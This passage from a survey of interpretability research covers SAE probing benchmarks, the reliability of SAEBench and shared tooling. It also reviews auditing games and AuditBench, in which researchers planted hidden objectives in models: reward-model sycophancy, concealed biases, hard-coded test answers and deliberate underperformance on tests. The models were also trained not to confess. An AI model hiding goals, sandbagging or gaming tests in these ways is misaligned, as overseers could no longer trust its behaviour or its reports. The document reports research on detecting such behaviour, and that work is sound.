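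### SAE probes on 113 datasets

Detection is often harder in practice because examples are scarce or badly labelled. An SAE might help, since a probe limited to a few meaningful features has fewer ways to fit accidental patterns in the data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 datasets, with tasks such as identifying front-page headlines and recognising basketball players by name.

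Their main comparison simulates a practitioner choosing a probe. For each dataset, they trained several kinds of ordinary probe, chose the one that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the process to see whether the test scores improved. They called this the "quiver of arrows" test, with each kind of probe as an arrow. SAE probes can win on a few datasets without improving the overall result, if on others they do best on validation data but worse on test data than the ordinary probes they replace.

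With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes were selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. They brought no meaningful average gain when Kantamneni and colleagues cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one class rare. With deliberately wrong labels, they did no better than ordinary logistic regression. They also generalised worse to altered text. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 after the researchers translated the test prompts into French. Its label did not indicate that it was specific to the English words.

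Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes that could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues allowed this, the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat baselines that read only the last token rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% once they gave the baselines a good way to read the whole text too, so more than half of the apparent wins depended on weak baselines.

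SAEs were useful for inspecting data. One feature seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, and it conflicted with many of the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Those labels were often wrong. Ordinary logistic regression led to the same discovery, though the single SAE feature did considerably better on the mislabelled sentences.

The study also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. Over the same period, papers had repeatedly reported better reconstruction. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the two lead researchers, Subhash and Josh, concluded that reconstruction may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

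### Google DeepMind changes course

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a similar failure on a safety task. They wanted to detect prompts in which a user asks for help with something harmful, including prompts with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around the model's safeguards. They trained probes with some jailbreaks and tested them with others. The test also included harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as repeating a harmful prompt in capital letters.

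Probes based on a few SAE features coped worse with the unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe, although the team had expected them to cope better. The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data well. A probe using about 20 features fit it well and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

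Part of the problem was that the SAE reconstructions lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals, its score on the unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.04 to 0.05. Its score on the training data fell by only about 0.001, so the loss would have been easy to miss. The SAEs helped the team notice that, in the training data, only the harmless prompts contained questions, a flaw that any probe could have exploited. The team fixed this before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

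The team decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority for the time being. It found its own result disheartening but not sufficient reason for the change, and parallel findings, including those from AxBench and from Kantamneni and colleagues, persuaded it. The team still saw a use for SAEs in exploring models and debugging data. But it suspected that the field had over-invested in them, and advised researchers to spend less effort on improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity.

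In December 2025 the team criticized reconstruction error more bluntly. Some designs had reduced it, but the team could not say what a lower error meant or how low it needed to be. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and thought it could have progressed much faster with tests on practical tasks. After the first six months, it felt it had learned little about whether SAEs could explain any activation in an understandable way.

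This is good evidence that comparisons with baselines can redirect research quickly, since AxBench, the probing study and DeepMind's report all appeared within three months. The three papers were not fully independent, because Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both the probing study and the DeepMind report, though AxBench came mostly from Stanford. The change did not obviously narrow the field, since a large team moved away from the most popular method and towards several others, including comparisons between models and studies of models trained to deceive.

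### Running the same test five times

Researchers who continued to work on SAEs needed to know which ones were better, and SAEBench became the usual way to find out. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin, who had helped build SAEBench, checked whether its scores could support such decisions. The paper covered six metrics, including sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that was added to SAEBench after publication. It is based on the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, while the original sparse probing metric used five.

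The first check was to run every test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE. Only the random seed changed, which affects choices such as which features the interpretability test samples. Because the SAE was identical each time, all the variation was noise. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the average score, and the smallest gap between two SAEs that would be reliable if a researcher tested each once:

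| Metric | Average score | Noise | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Original sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features removed | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

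The last column comes from a standard formula. If one score has a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of *s*√2. Five runs give only a rough estimate of *s*, so the usual multiplier for 95% confidence rises from 1.96 to 2.78:

smallest reliable gap = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

Suppose a researcher changes the training of an SAE and its TPP score with 50 features removed rises from 0.094 to 0.150. For this metric, *s* is 0.021, which gives a threshold of 0.083. The gain of 0.056 falls below it, even though a paper could call this a 60% improvement. Two equally good SAEs would differ by at least 0.056 about 13% of the time. On sae-probes, the same gain would be seven times that benchmark's threshold.

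By the same formula, averaging three runs of each SAE lowers the TPP threshold to about 0.048, and averaging five lowers it to about 0.031. The audit gives smaller multiples of *s* for repeated runs, but these don't follow from its formula. The thresholds assume a single planned comparison. A researcher who tries ten variants and reports the best one needs a larger gap, because the highest of ten noisy scores is probably inflated by chance.

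### Scores that fall as training proceeds

A good metric should usually rise as an SAE trains. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at 28 points during training. Most metrics rose, but TPP and SCR fell for all four SAEs when the test removed 50 or more features. Even with 10 features removed, which the audit treats as the standard setting, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, so anyone relying on it would have concluded that they were better before training finished.

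The next test was closer to the decisions researchers make every day. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of nested dictionary sizes used at each training step, running each version three times from different random starting points. Chanin then split the variation in every score into differences between versions, differences between training runs of the same version, and fluctuations during a run.

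Only seven of 34 scores separated the versions reliably, meaning that the choice of version accounted for more than 20% of the variation. Four were basic measurements, three of reconstruction and one of the share of features that ever become active. The other three were two settings of sae-probes and RAVEL's disentanglement score. For SCR with 10 features removed, the version accounted for 9% of the variation, and a different version scored best in each of the three rounds of training. With four versions, this would happen by chance 38% of the time, so it illustrates the problem but isn't strong evidence of it.

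The measures that best distinguish similar SAEs are largely the reconstruction measures that SAEBench was supposed to improve on. These are precise, but the property they measure may matter little. Most of the tests of more useful properties are too noisy to guide small changes.

The metrics also ranked the SAEs differently. Chanin compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The average correlation was 0.44 for the four SAEs with large differences and 0.08 for the four similar ones. In the similar group, the original sparse probing test's rankings for one feature and for ten had a correlation of −0.4. Rankings of four items are crude, but the drop from 0.44 to 0.08 suggests that SAEBench can tell SAEs apart only when they differ a lot.

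### Synthetic activations with known features

A metric can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso had released earlier in 2026. The benchmark generates artificial activations instead of taking them from a language model. It starts with 16,384 random directions, which serve as the true features, and adds up a few of them at varying strengths to make each activation. The SAE receives only these sums. Some features are common and others rare, and many are arranged in hierarchies, where a feature can be active only if its parent is, as "pig" requires "mammal".

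Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on these activations. Each SAE could represent up to 4,096 features. Because the true directions were known, Chanin could measure how closely each SAE's directions matched them, then check whether SAEs with closer matches scored higher on the benchmarks.

Sparse probing was reasonably reliable. For features common enough that the SAEs should have learned them, its scores correlated with true quality at 0.48 to 0.87, depending on the task and the number of features. Its main weakness was that SAEs could get near-perfect scores too easily. With 16 features, nearly every SAE scored above 99% on the simplest tasks, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

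At the standard setting, TPP scores had almost no correlation with SAE quality (−0.03). SCR's correlation was 0.65 at the standard setting but −0.64 with 500 features removed, so better SAEs generally got worse scores at that setting. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true features, and it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR at the standard setting. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both SCR and TPP.

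Results on artificial data depend on how the data is designed. When Chanin altered how often features were active or how much their strengths varied, SCR's correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though with only five trained SAEs in each case. In a separate synthetic test, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features. This result is much less encouraging than the match of 0.56 or better in Chanin's experiment, although the two figures measure different things. Neither measures how many features an SAE recovers from a real language model.

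### What survives the audit

SAEBench's most interesting result was the success of Matryoshka SAEs, but two of the five metrics they led on were SCR and TPP. Without those, the remaining evidence comes from absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. Chanin did not audit the absorption metric, and RAVEL's disentanglement score held up well. The original sparse probing results were too close together to add much. The audit therefore narrows the finding but does not overturn it. Karvonen and colleagues also compared designs over a range of sparsity levels, which is safer than comparing two single scores.

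Some metrics that passed the audit still fail to detect a serious fault in an SAE's decoder. Chanin took a trained SAE and shuffled its decoder, so that each feature was active at the right times but added the wrong direction. Such an SAE can't reconstruct the model's activations, and steering with its features wouldn't work. Its scores on sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability barely changed, because those tests depend only on when features are active. SCR and TPP fell to about zero, and RAVEL's score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. If researchers drop SCR and TPP, as the audit advises, RAVEL will be the only remaining metric of the six that can detect this fault, and SAEBench's version of RAVEL works only for Gemma-2-2B.

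The audit does not show that SAEs are useless or that newer designs are no better than old ones. If a test can't detect small improvements, a flat trend like the one in the probing study may hide real progress. The training experiments used a single language model, and the synthetic experiments could not cover RAVEL or automated interpretability, which need real text or a real model. A metric that passed every check could still be biased in ways nobody could detect without knowing a real model's features.

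Apart from the basic reconstruction measures, sae-probes was the most reliable test of SAE quality in the audit. It uses 113 datasets instead of five and chooses the settings of its probes more carefully. Chanin recommends improving the rest of SAEBench in similar ways, with a larger and more varied set of datasets, steadier probes, and a reproducible choice of features instead of a new random sample each time.

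## Blind auditing exercises as tests of interpretability tools

An auditing game scores what investigators can do with a method's output, whereas MIB and SAEBench score the output itself. One team trains a language model to have a hidden goal or habit, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. The first team can mark the answers because it planted the behaviour, as Casper and colleagues did with trojans in an image classifier. Investigators can use any method their access allows, so the exercise compares SAEs directly with clever prompts or searches through the training data.

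### The first game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to please reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how this worked:

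1. The model first trained on text that included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

The model also acted on biases it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general goal as well as 47 specific behaviors.

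Four teams then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden goal within the three days allowed. Between them, they used SAEs, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal the goal. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the goal.

This result is weak evidence for interpretability. The losing team could neither use an SAE nor search the documents, and its members may have been less skilled or less lucky. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be this one. A fair test of SAEs would need many teams with the same data, half of them with SAEs and half without.

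That isn't practical with people, who can't replay the game once they know the answer. The target also took an estimated 8 to 12 months of full-time work to build. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), Marks pointed out other flaws in the exercise. The long training made the model odd in ways unrelated to its goal, and some of the documents more or less state the answer.

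### Replacing the investigators with agents

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, July 2025) tested AI agents on the same game. An agent with chat, interpretability tools and a way to search the training data found the hidden goal 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The tools were the same, so success can depend heavily on how an investigator works.

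Because agents can start afresh each time, researchers can remove one tool and measure the difference. Bricken and colleagues found that both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. But the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the model's own data and failed with one whose training text did not include the planted documents. The SAE that worked may have been mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

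The researchers had only one good auditing game, so they had to develop and test their agents on the same model, which risks overfitting. Marks wanted agents' success on a standard set of games to become the measure of progress in auditing, but no such set existed yet.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 56 models, all based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each of the 14 behaviours is planted in four models. Some, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. Others, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, show up only in the right circumstances.

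The researchers planted each behaviour with either example conversations or synthetic documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either good replies to probing questions or a tougher method that also penalised earlier confessions. This gave four models per behaviour, one for each combination of methods.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates each model through ordinary chat, usually with one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it submits ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them is right. With 16 attempts per model, each tool gets 896 investigations. These are some of the overall results:

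| Extra tool | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Automated text completion | Has the target continue raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | Has the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | Supplies the first words of the target's reply | 51.6% |
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Petri | Provides transcripts of another auditing agent's test conversations | 30.9% |
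| Honesty steering | Adds a direction computed from honest and dishonest answers | 22.3% |

The top three are black-box tools, which use only the target's inputs and outputs. In each, a second language model writes many varied prompts and the tool runs them all. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone. The agent often neglected them, and it never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

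White-box tools, which read or change activations, were less successful. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, were among the best of them. SAEs gave little benefit overall, though they helped in individual cases. On a model sceptical of AI regulation, SAEs raised the agent's successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, activation oracles to 14, and two of the automated black-box tools to 15.

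Success rates depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Automated text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. The gap probably arises because the documents were raw text and the tool has the model continue raw text. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and been penalised for confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) also found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that interpretability results depend strongly on how researchers train the test model.

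A low score can be the investigator's fault rather than the tool's. One model wrote programs that hard-coded test answers. SAE features pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. A better investigator might have solved the case with the same evidence. Tools can also mislead the investigator. Honesty steering made models admit to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

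In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues do not penalise wrong guesses if one of the ten is right, and every model has something to find, so the benchmark is a poor guide to false alarms, which would be a serious problem in a real audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe an Anthropic exercise that included benign models. They report that a human working with an auditing agent identified the three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two benign ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

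Some planted behaviours may also be weaker than the answer key implies. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 AuditBench models against criteria set in advance. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified Qwen3-14B. Seven passed. The choice of comparison model suggests that the 13 were the smaller Qwen versions released alongside the main set. In the benchmark team's own tests, all 56 Llama models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

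*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a new kind of tool on AuditBench. The team used hundreds of models with known planted behaviours to train an add-on that makes a model describe its own behaviours. They reported that an agent with this tool succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. But the AuditBench paper reports 58.0% for automated text completion, only one point lower.

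Shenoy and colleagues also tried their adapter on two models from a blind exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, in which a red team had trained models to underperform deliberately on tests. Ten detection methods had failed to identify such models reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of the two models' responses described deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't deliberately underperform. This difference could be enough to raise suspicion, but the adapter did not identify the specific behaviour.

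### What prompting would have revealed anyway

If a model readily explains itself, an interpretability tool may get credit for something an investigator could have learned by asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Pando* by using 720 small models that make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each rule depends on one to four of ten facts, such as a car's colour or horsepower. Some models learned to explain the real rule, some learned no explanation, and some learned to cite a false rule based on other facts.

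An agent saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of a tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions. When the models gave honest explanations, asking them for their reasons worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based methods raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Close relatives of these methods had also done best at finding circuits in MIB. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Their output mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt, whether or not the decision depended on them.

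Rules this simple are much easier to describe than a hidden goal, so the failure of most of the white-box tools is discouraging. But the test required predicting decisions exactly, and a tool that was poor at this could still give an investigator a useful lead.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation into a short English text instead of a list of features. It has two parts, both made from copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that allows an accurate reconstruction, measured by the fraction of variance explained:

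FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

Guessing the average activation every time gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the text to be readable, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 to encourage readability. Accuracy was a bigger problem, because NLAs often invented details about the prompt. The researchers therefore looked for themes that recurred across several tokens and checked them with other methods.

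A blind test reused the model that pleases reward models. The investigator was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no knowledge of the original game. It had access to different combinations of chat, an NLA, an SAE and a search tool for the training data. The agent had to do more than find the target's odd behaviours. To win, it had to establish in its report that the target knew these behaviours exploited documented biases in reward models.

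Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA to the reply and found text about "known reward model biases". SAEs trained on general text did not help. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them.

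The baselines were stronger when agents could search the training data. NLAs still raised the success rate when agents had all the data, because the agents mostly searched the later stages of training and overlooked the invented documents. When agents had only the earlier text, which contained those documents, a simple search worked well and NLAs added nothing. So NLAs were most useful when there was no revealing text to search for, which could easily happen in a real audit.

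However, several choices helped the NLA. Its verbaliser started as a copy of the target, so it carried some of the planted knowledge in its weights. The team applied it at a layer where earlier researchers had already found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from an NLA at a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models, and a blind auditor wouldn't know which layer to choose. The team also changed the earlier grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which seems fair but benefits tools that produce such evidence.

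Even with these advantages, the agent failed at least 85% of the time. The results can't be compared directly with the 13% and 42% from 2025, because those agents used a different model and could search the training data.

### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

Training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave obvious traces. For example, if researchers train a model to keep a secret word, an investigator can look for a concept that is active as the model begins to reply but appears nowhere in the prompt. This method is less likely to work on a natural behaviour, because its cause is often in the prompt.

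*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on natural behaviours. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused most of the errors. The researchers collected many such experiments and asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which edits to a prompt would change the behaviour.

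The agent did no better with activation oracles, NLAs or SAEs than with the transcript alone. The researchers had chosen these tools because of their success in earlier auditing games, and three of the four researchers had helped develop NLAs. The result held for both target models, and agents based on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. The cause appeared explicitly in the NLA text for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

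This is strong evidence that success in an auditing game may not carry over to ordinary models. The comparison is indirect, though. The agent had to judge a suggested cause, whereas an auditor has to think of one. The researchers also excluded activation patching and steering, because those methods come close to running the experiment the agent had to predict. Nobody knows how many of the results an ideal investigator could have predicted.

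Shenoy and colleagues made a smaller but more direct comparison for introspection adapters by varying when they planted two AuditBench behaviours. The model described the behaviour in 22% to 26% of responses when they added it after training the adapter, but in only 8% to 10% when it was already in the base model throughout the adapter's training. A tool for finding recent changes may therefore miss problems that were there from the start.

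Better test models could narrow the gap. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends training on several measures of realism as well as the target behaviour, and reports that these measures correlate with audit results. It also warns that researchers could optimise for the measures without making the models more realistic. Marks suggested using problems that companies discovered only after release, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. Auditors could then look for a known natural fault, but nobody would know how many other faults they had missed.

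## Shared tools and collaborations between laboratories

Many of the experiments described so far relied on software or trained SAEs that others had released. AxBench, for example, took its concepts from Google DeepMind's public SAEs. In 2021, newcomers had very few such resources to use.

### What a newcomer had to build alone

PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, normally returns only the output when it runs a language model. To read or change an activation, a researcher has to write a hook, a short function that PyTorch calls whenever the model reaches a chosen part. Early mechanistic work relied on handwritten hooks, according to *nnterp* (2025), which describes a later library.

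*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) gives an example in which increasing the activations of three neurons in Llama-3.1-8B makes it continue "The truth is the" with "lie" instead of "truth". The researcher has to find the right layer in the model's code, write a function that overwrites the three activations, attach it as a hook, run the model and remove the hook. This takes only six lines of code, but a circuit study repeats such edits for every attention head, and hooks written for one model often fail on another because each model family has its own names and internal layout. Anyone who wanted to study sparse autoencoder (SAE) features also had to train an SAE first.

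Anthropic's researchers had an internal tool, Garçon, for inspecting and changing large models. Neel Nanda lost access to such tools when he left the company to do independent research. He released the TransformerLens library in 2022, and wrote in his notes on it that he had been "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling".

### TransformerLens

TransformerLens originally copied each model's weights into one common implementation, so an attention head's output had the same name in every model, and code written for one model worked on the others. A single command ran the model and saved its activations. Nanda wanted people outside large organisations to be able to work on open problems with a small model in an online notebook.

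Early work that used TransformerLens included the studies of modular addition and automated circuit discovery. By 2025 more than 500 public code repositories depended on the library, according to a supporter's comment on Manifund, a site for funding such projects. Its upkeep depended on small grants. That year the maintainer, Bryce Meyer, asked for $10,000 to spend two months working on a new version, and Neel Nanda provided the money.

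Somebody had to rewrite every new type of model to fit the common implementation. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026), who took over as maintainer in February 2026, calls this the biggest problem with the earlier versions. Support for new models lagged behind the field, and any difference from the original code could introduce a bug. Version 3, released on 17 April 2026, keeps each model's original code and adds a layer that translates the names. It covers about 9,000 models of 48 types, up from about 200 models in version 2.

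### Remote access to large models

A library doesn't help a researcher who can't run the model. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 810 gigabytes just to hold its parameters at two bytes each, which would fill more than ten 80-gigabyte processors. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues introduced two linked tools for this problem in July 2024, with support from the US National Science Foundation. One is a library called nnsight and the other is a computing service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). They work in three steps:

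1. The researcher writes an experiment in ordinary PyTorch style. Instead of running it at once, nnsight records the operations as a graph.
2. The library sends the graph to NDIF, which already has the model in memory.
3. NDIF runs the model, carries out the operations at the right points and returns only the results that the researcher asked to keep.

Garçon allowed users to run any code inside a model, so each user needed a separate copy. NDIF applies each user's edits only during that user's run and doesn't change the stored weights, so many people can share one copy. In the NDIF team's tests of activation patching, the service was faster than a researcher's own computing node for models with 3 billion parameters or more. NDIF doesn't give access to closed models such as Claude, although the team argues that companies could offer a similar service without releasing their weights. *eDIF*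 (2025) describes a European project to build a compatible service.

### Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, its collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the Gemma 2 models, in 2024. Researchers could then study features, or test new ways of using them, without training SAEs themselves. Working on the same features also made their results easier to compare. But any fault in a shared collection affects everyone who uses it, as the bad labels did in AxBench.

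Neuronpedia is a website for exploring features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs). According to its own listing, it hosts Gemma Scope, the SAEs from SAEBench, and releases from OpenAI and Fudan University. Visitors can also trace circuits there without running the model themselves. They had generated more than 7,000 circuit graphs by August 2025, though this figure doesn't show how many people used the site or how many graphs led to research.

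### Five organisations replicate circuit tracing

When Anthropic published its circuit tracing results in March 2025, outsiders could not check its graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku because they had no access to the model's internals. They could only try the method on other models. On 6 August, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published a joint study of such attempts, which Lin (2025) announced in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*.

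Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe three versions of the software. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme wrote one, EleutherAI independently wrote another, and Goodfire built a third for its own use. The fellows' version could use Gemma Scope's transcoders, the imitation networks that circuit tracing depends on, so Google DeepMind had already supplied one of the most expensive components.

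The replications reproduced many of the original findings. Gemma-2-2B also activated features for Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, though some paths skipped this step. Goodfire re-examined the dates task in GPT-2, and its results differed somewhat from the circuit that researchers had found by hand. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help the model choose a later year.

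The joint study also exposed a weakness in the method. Other researchers had evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, much as the small network did for modular addition. The graphs instead showed something closer to a lookup table, with features for particular combinations of numbers. Transcoders may therefore reproduce a model's answers while breaking up the structure that produces them.

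The organisations also compared transcoder designs on GPT-2. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to several later layers, generally captured more of the computation than transcoders that handled each layer separately, even with the same number of parameters. Adding a direct connection from input to output improved reconstruction but generally did not improve the graphs, so reconstruction was a poor guide to usefulness, as it was with SAEs.

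No single group could have provided this combination of independently written software, ready-made transcoders and a public site. The replication was not fully independent, since Lindsey and Ameisen had led the original work, and it used models much smaller than Haiku. But circuit tracing spread to several organisations within five months without a leaderboard, which is evidence that a field can move quickly when people share methods and code.

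Outsiders then extended the method. Fudan's OpenMOSS team added features for attention, which the original graphs had left unexplained, and Neuronpedia now offers these graphs for a small Qwen model. Anthropic has also adopted ideas from outside. In the October *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version of the company's technique for reading concepts from a model's middle layers, which included a change from a post on the forum LessWrong. They released their code with a demonstration on an open model.

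### A shared agenda and a shared benchmark

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al.), published in a peer-reviewed journal in September 2025, had nearly 30 authors from organizations including Goodfire, the evaluator METR, Harvard, MIT, Tel Aviv University and the University of Melbourne. If a single laboratory had reviewed the same literature, readers might have taken the review for that laboratory's own agenda.

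The review had to accommodate a disagreement about goals. Some researchers want to understand networks for the sake of understanding, while others think understanding without a practical use misses the point. The review recommends pursuing both aims together, with better benchmarks and comparisons against methods that don't look inside the model. A broad group was willing to endorse these recommendations, but that doesn't show they will work.

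The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, by Mueller and colleagues, lists 23 authors from ten institutions, plus some independent researchers. Five of them had worked on nnsight and NDIF. Gupta and Arcuschin had built InterpBench, the source of the benchmark's model with a known circuit, and Atticus Geiger had helped develop distributed alignment search. Together they could test both circuits and causal variables in one benchmark, which none of these earlier projects had offered. The drawback is that several authors were designing a test for methods they had helped create.

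None of MIB's 23 authors listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI as an affiliation, and only one, Michael Hanna, also co-wrote the joint circuit-tracing study. Two of the largest collaborations of 2025 therefore involved almost entirely separate groups, which may help explain why MIB did not become a standard for the whole field.

### Two communities studying the same models

This separation has a longer history. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe two communities that studied language models for years with limited contact.

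The older research community grew out of natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. By 2016 its members were publishing analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks. They trained probes, examined attention and looked for neurons that tracked grammar or sentiment. Their BlackboxNLP workshop began in 2018, and the field's main conference added a track for interpretability in 2020.

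The other community came out of research on image models. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods. In 2021 his group turned to language models, whose internal parts others were already studying. Many newcomers came from outside language processing, and some from outside machine learning. They often worried that advanced AI could threaten human survival, and hoped understanding models would reduce the risk.

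The newer community shared most of its work on blogs, forums and chat servers until mid-2023. Some members opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Many academics therefore didn't know the work existed, and those who did complained that it rediscovered old methods. For example, Nanda's guide to the field credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its use on neural networks to two papers from 2020.

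By 2024 the differences between the older and newer interpretability communities were more social than technical. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that people used "mechanistic" in four ways: for research into causal mechanisms, for any research into a model's internals, for the work of the newer community, and for interpretability in general. Charities concerned about AI risk had given millions of dollars in grants, which encouraged academics to adopt the label. Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community, which may influence their account, but they also credit the newcomers with making the subject popular.

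Workshops helped mechanistic interpretability researchers and language-processing researchers meet. BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic researchers to a panel in 2023. In 2024, a mechanistic interpretability workshop at a major machine-learning conference and a regional meeting in New England included established language-processing researchers among their speakers. Even so, Saphra and Wiegreffe found that mechanistic researchers rarely submitted to the specialised language-processing venues.

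MIB brought the communities closer through common work. Wiegreffe was its third author, and Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, was its last. Its 2025 competition put circuit discovery on the programme of the older community's workshop. In November 2026 Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, described the once scattered communities as increasingly converging under the term "mechanistic interpretability". A common name and shared venues make duplication less likely, but they could draw attention away from older approaches. Saphra and Wiegreffe noted, for instance, that using linguistics as an analytic tool was still a niche interest among mechanistic researchers.

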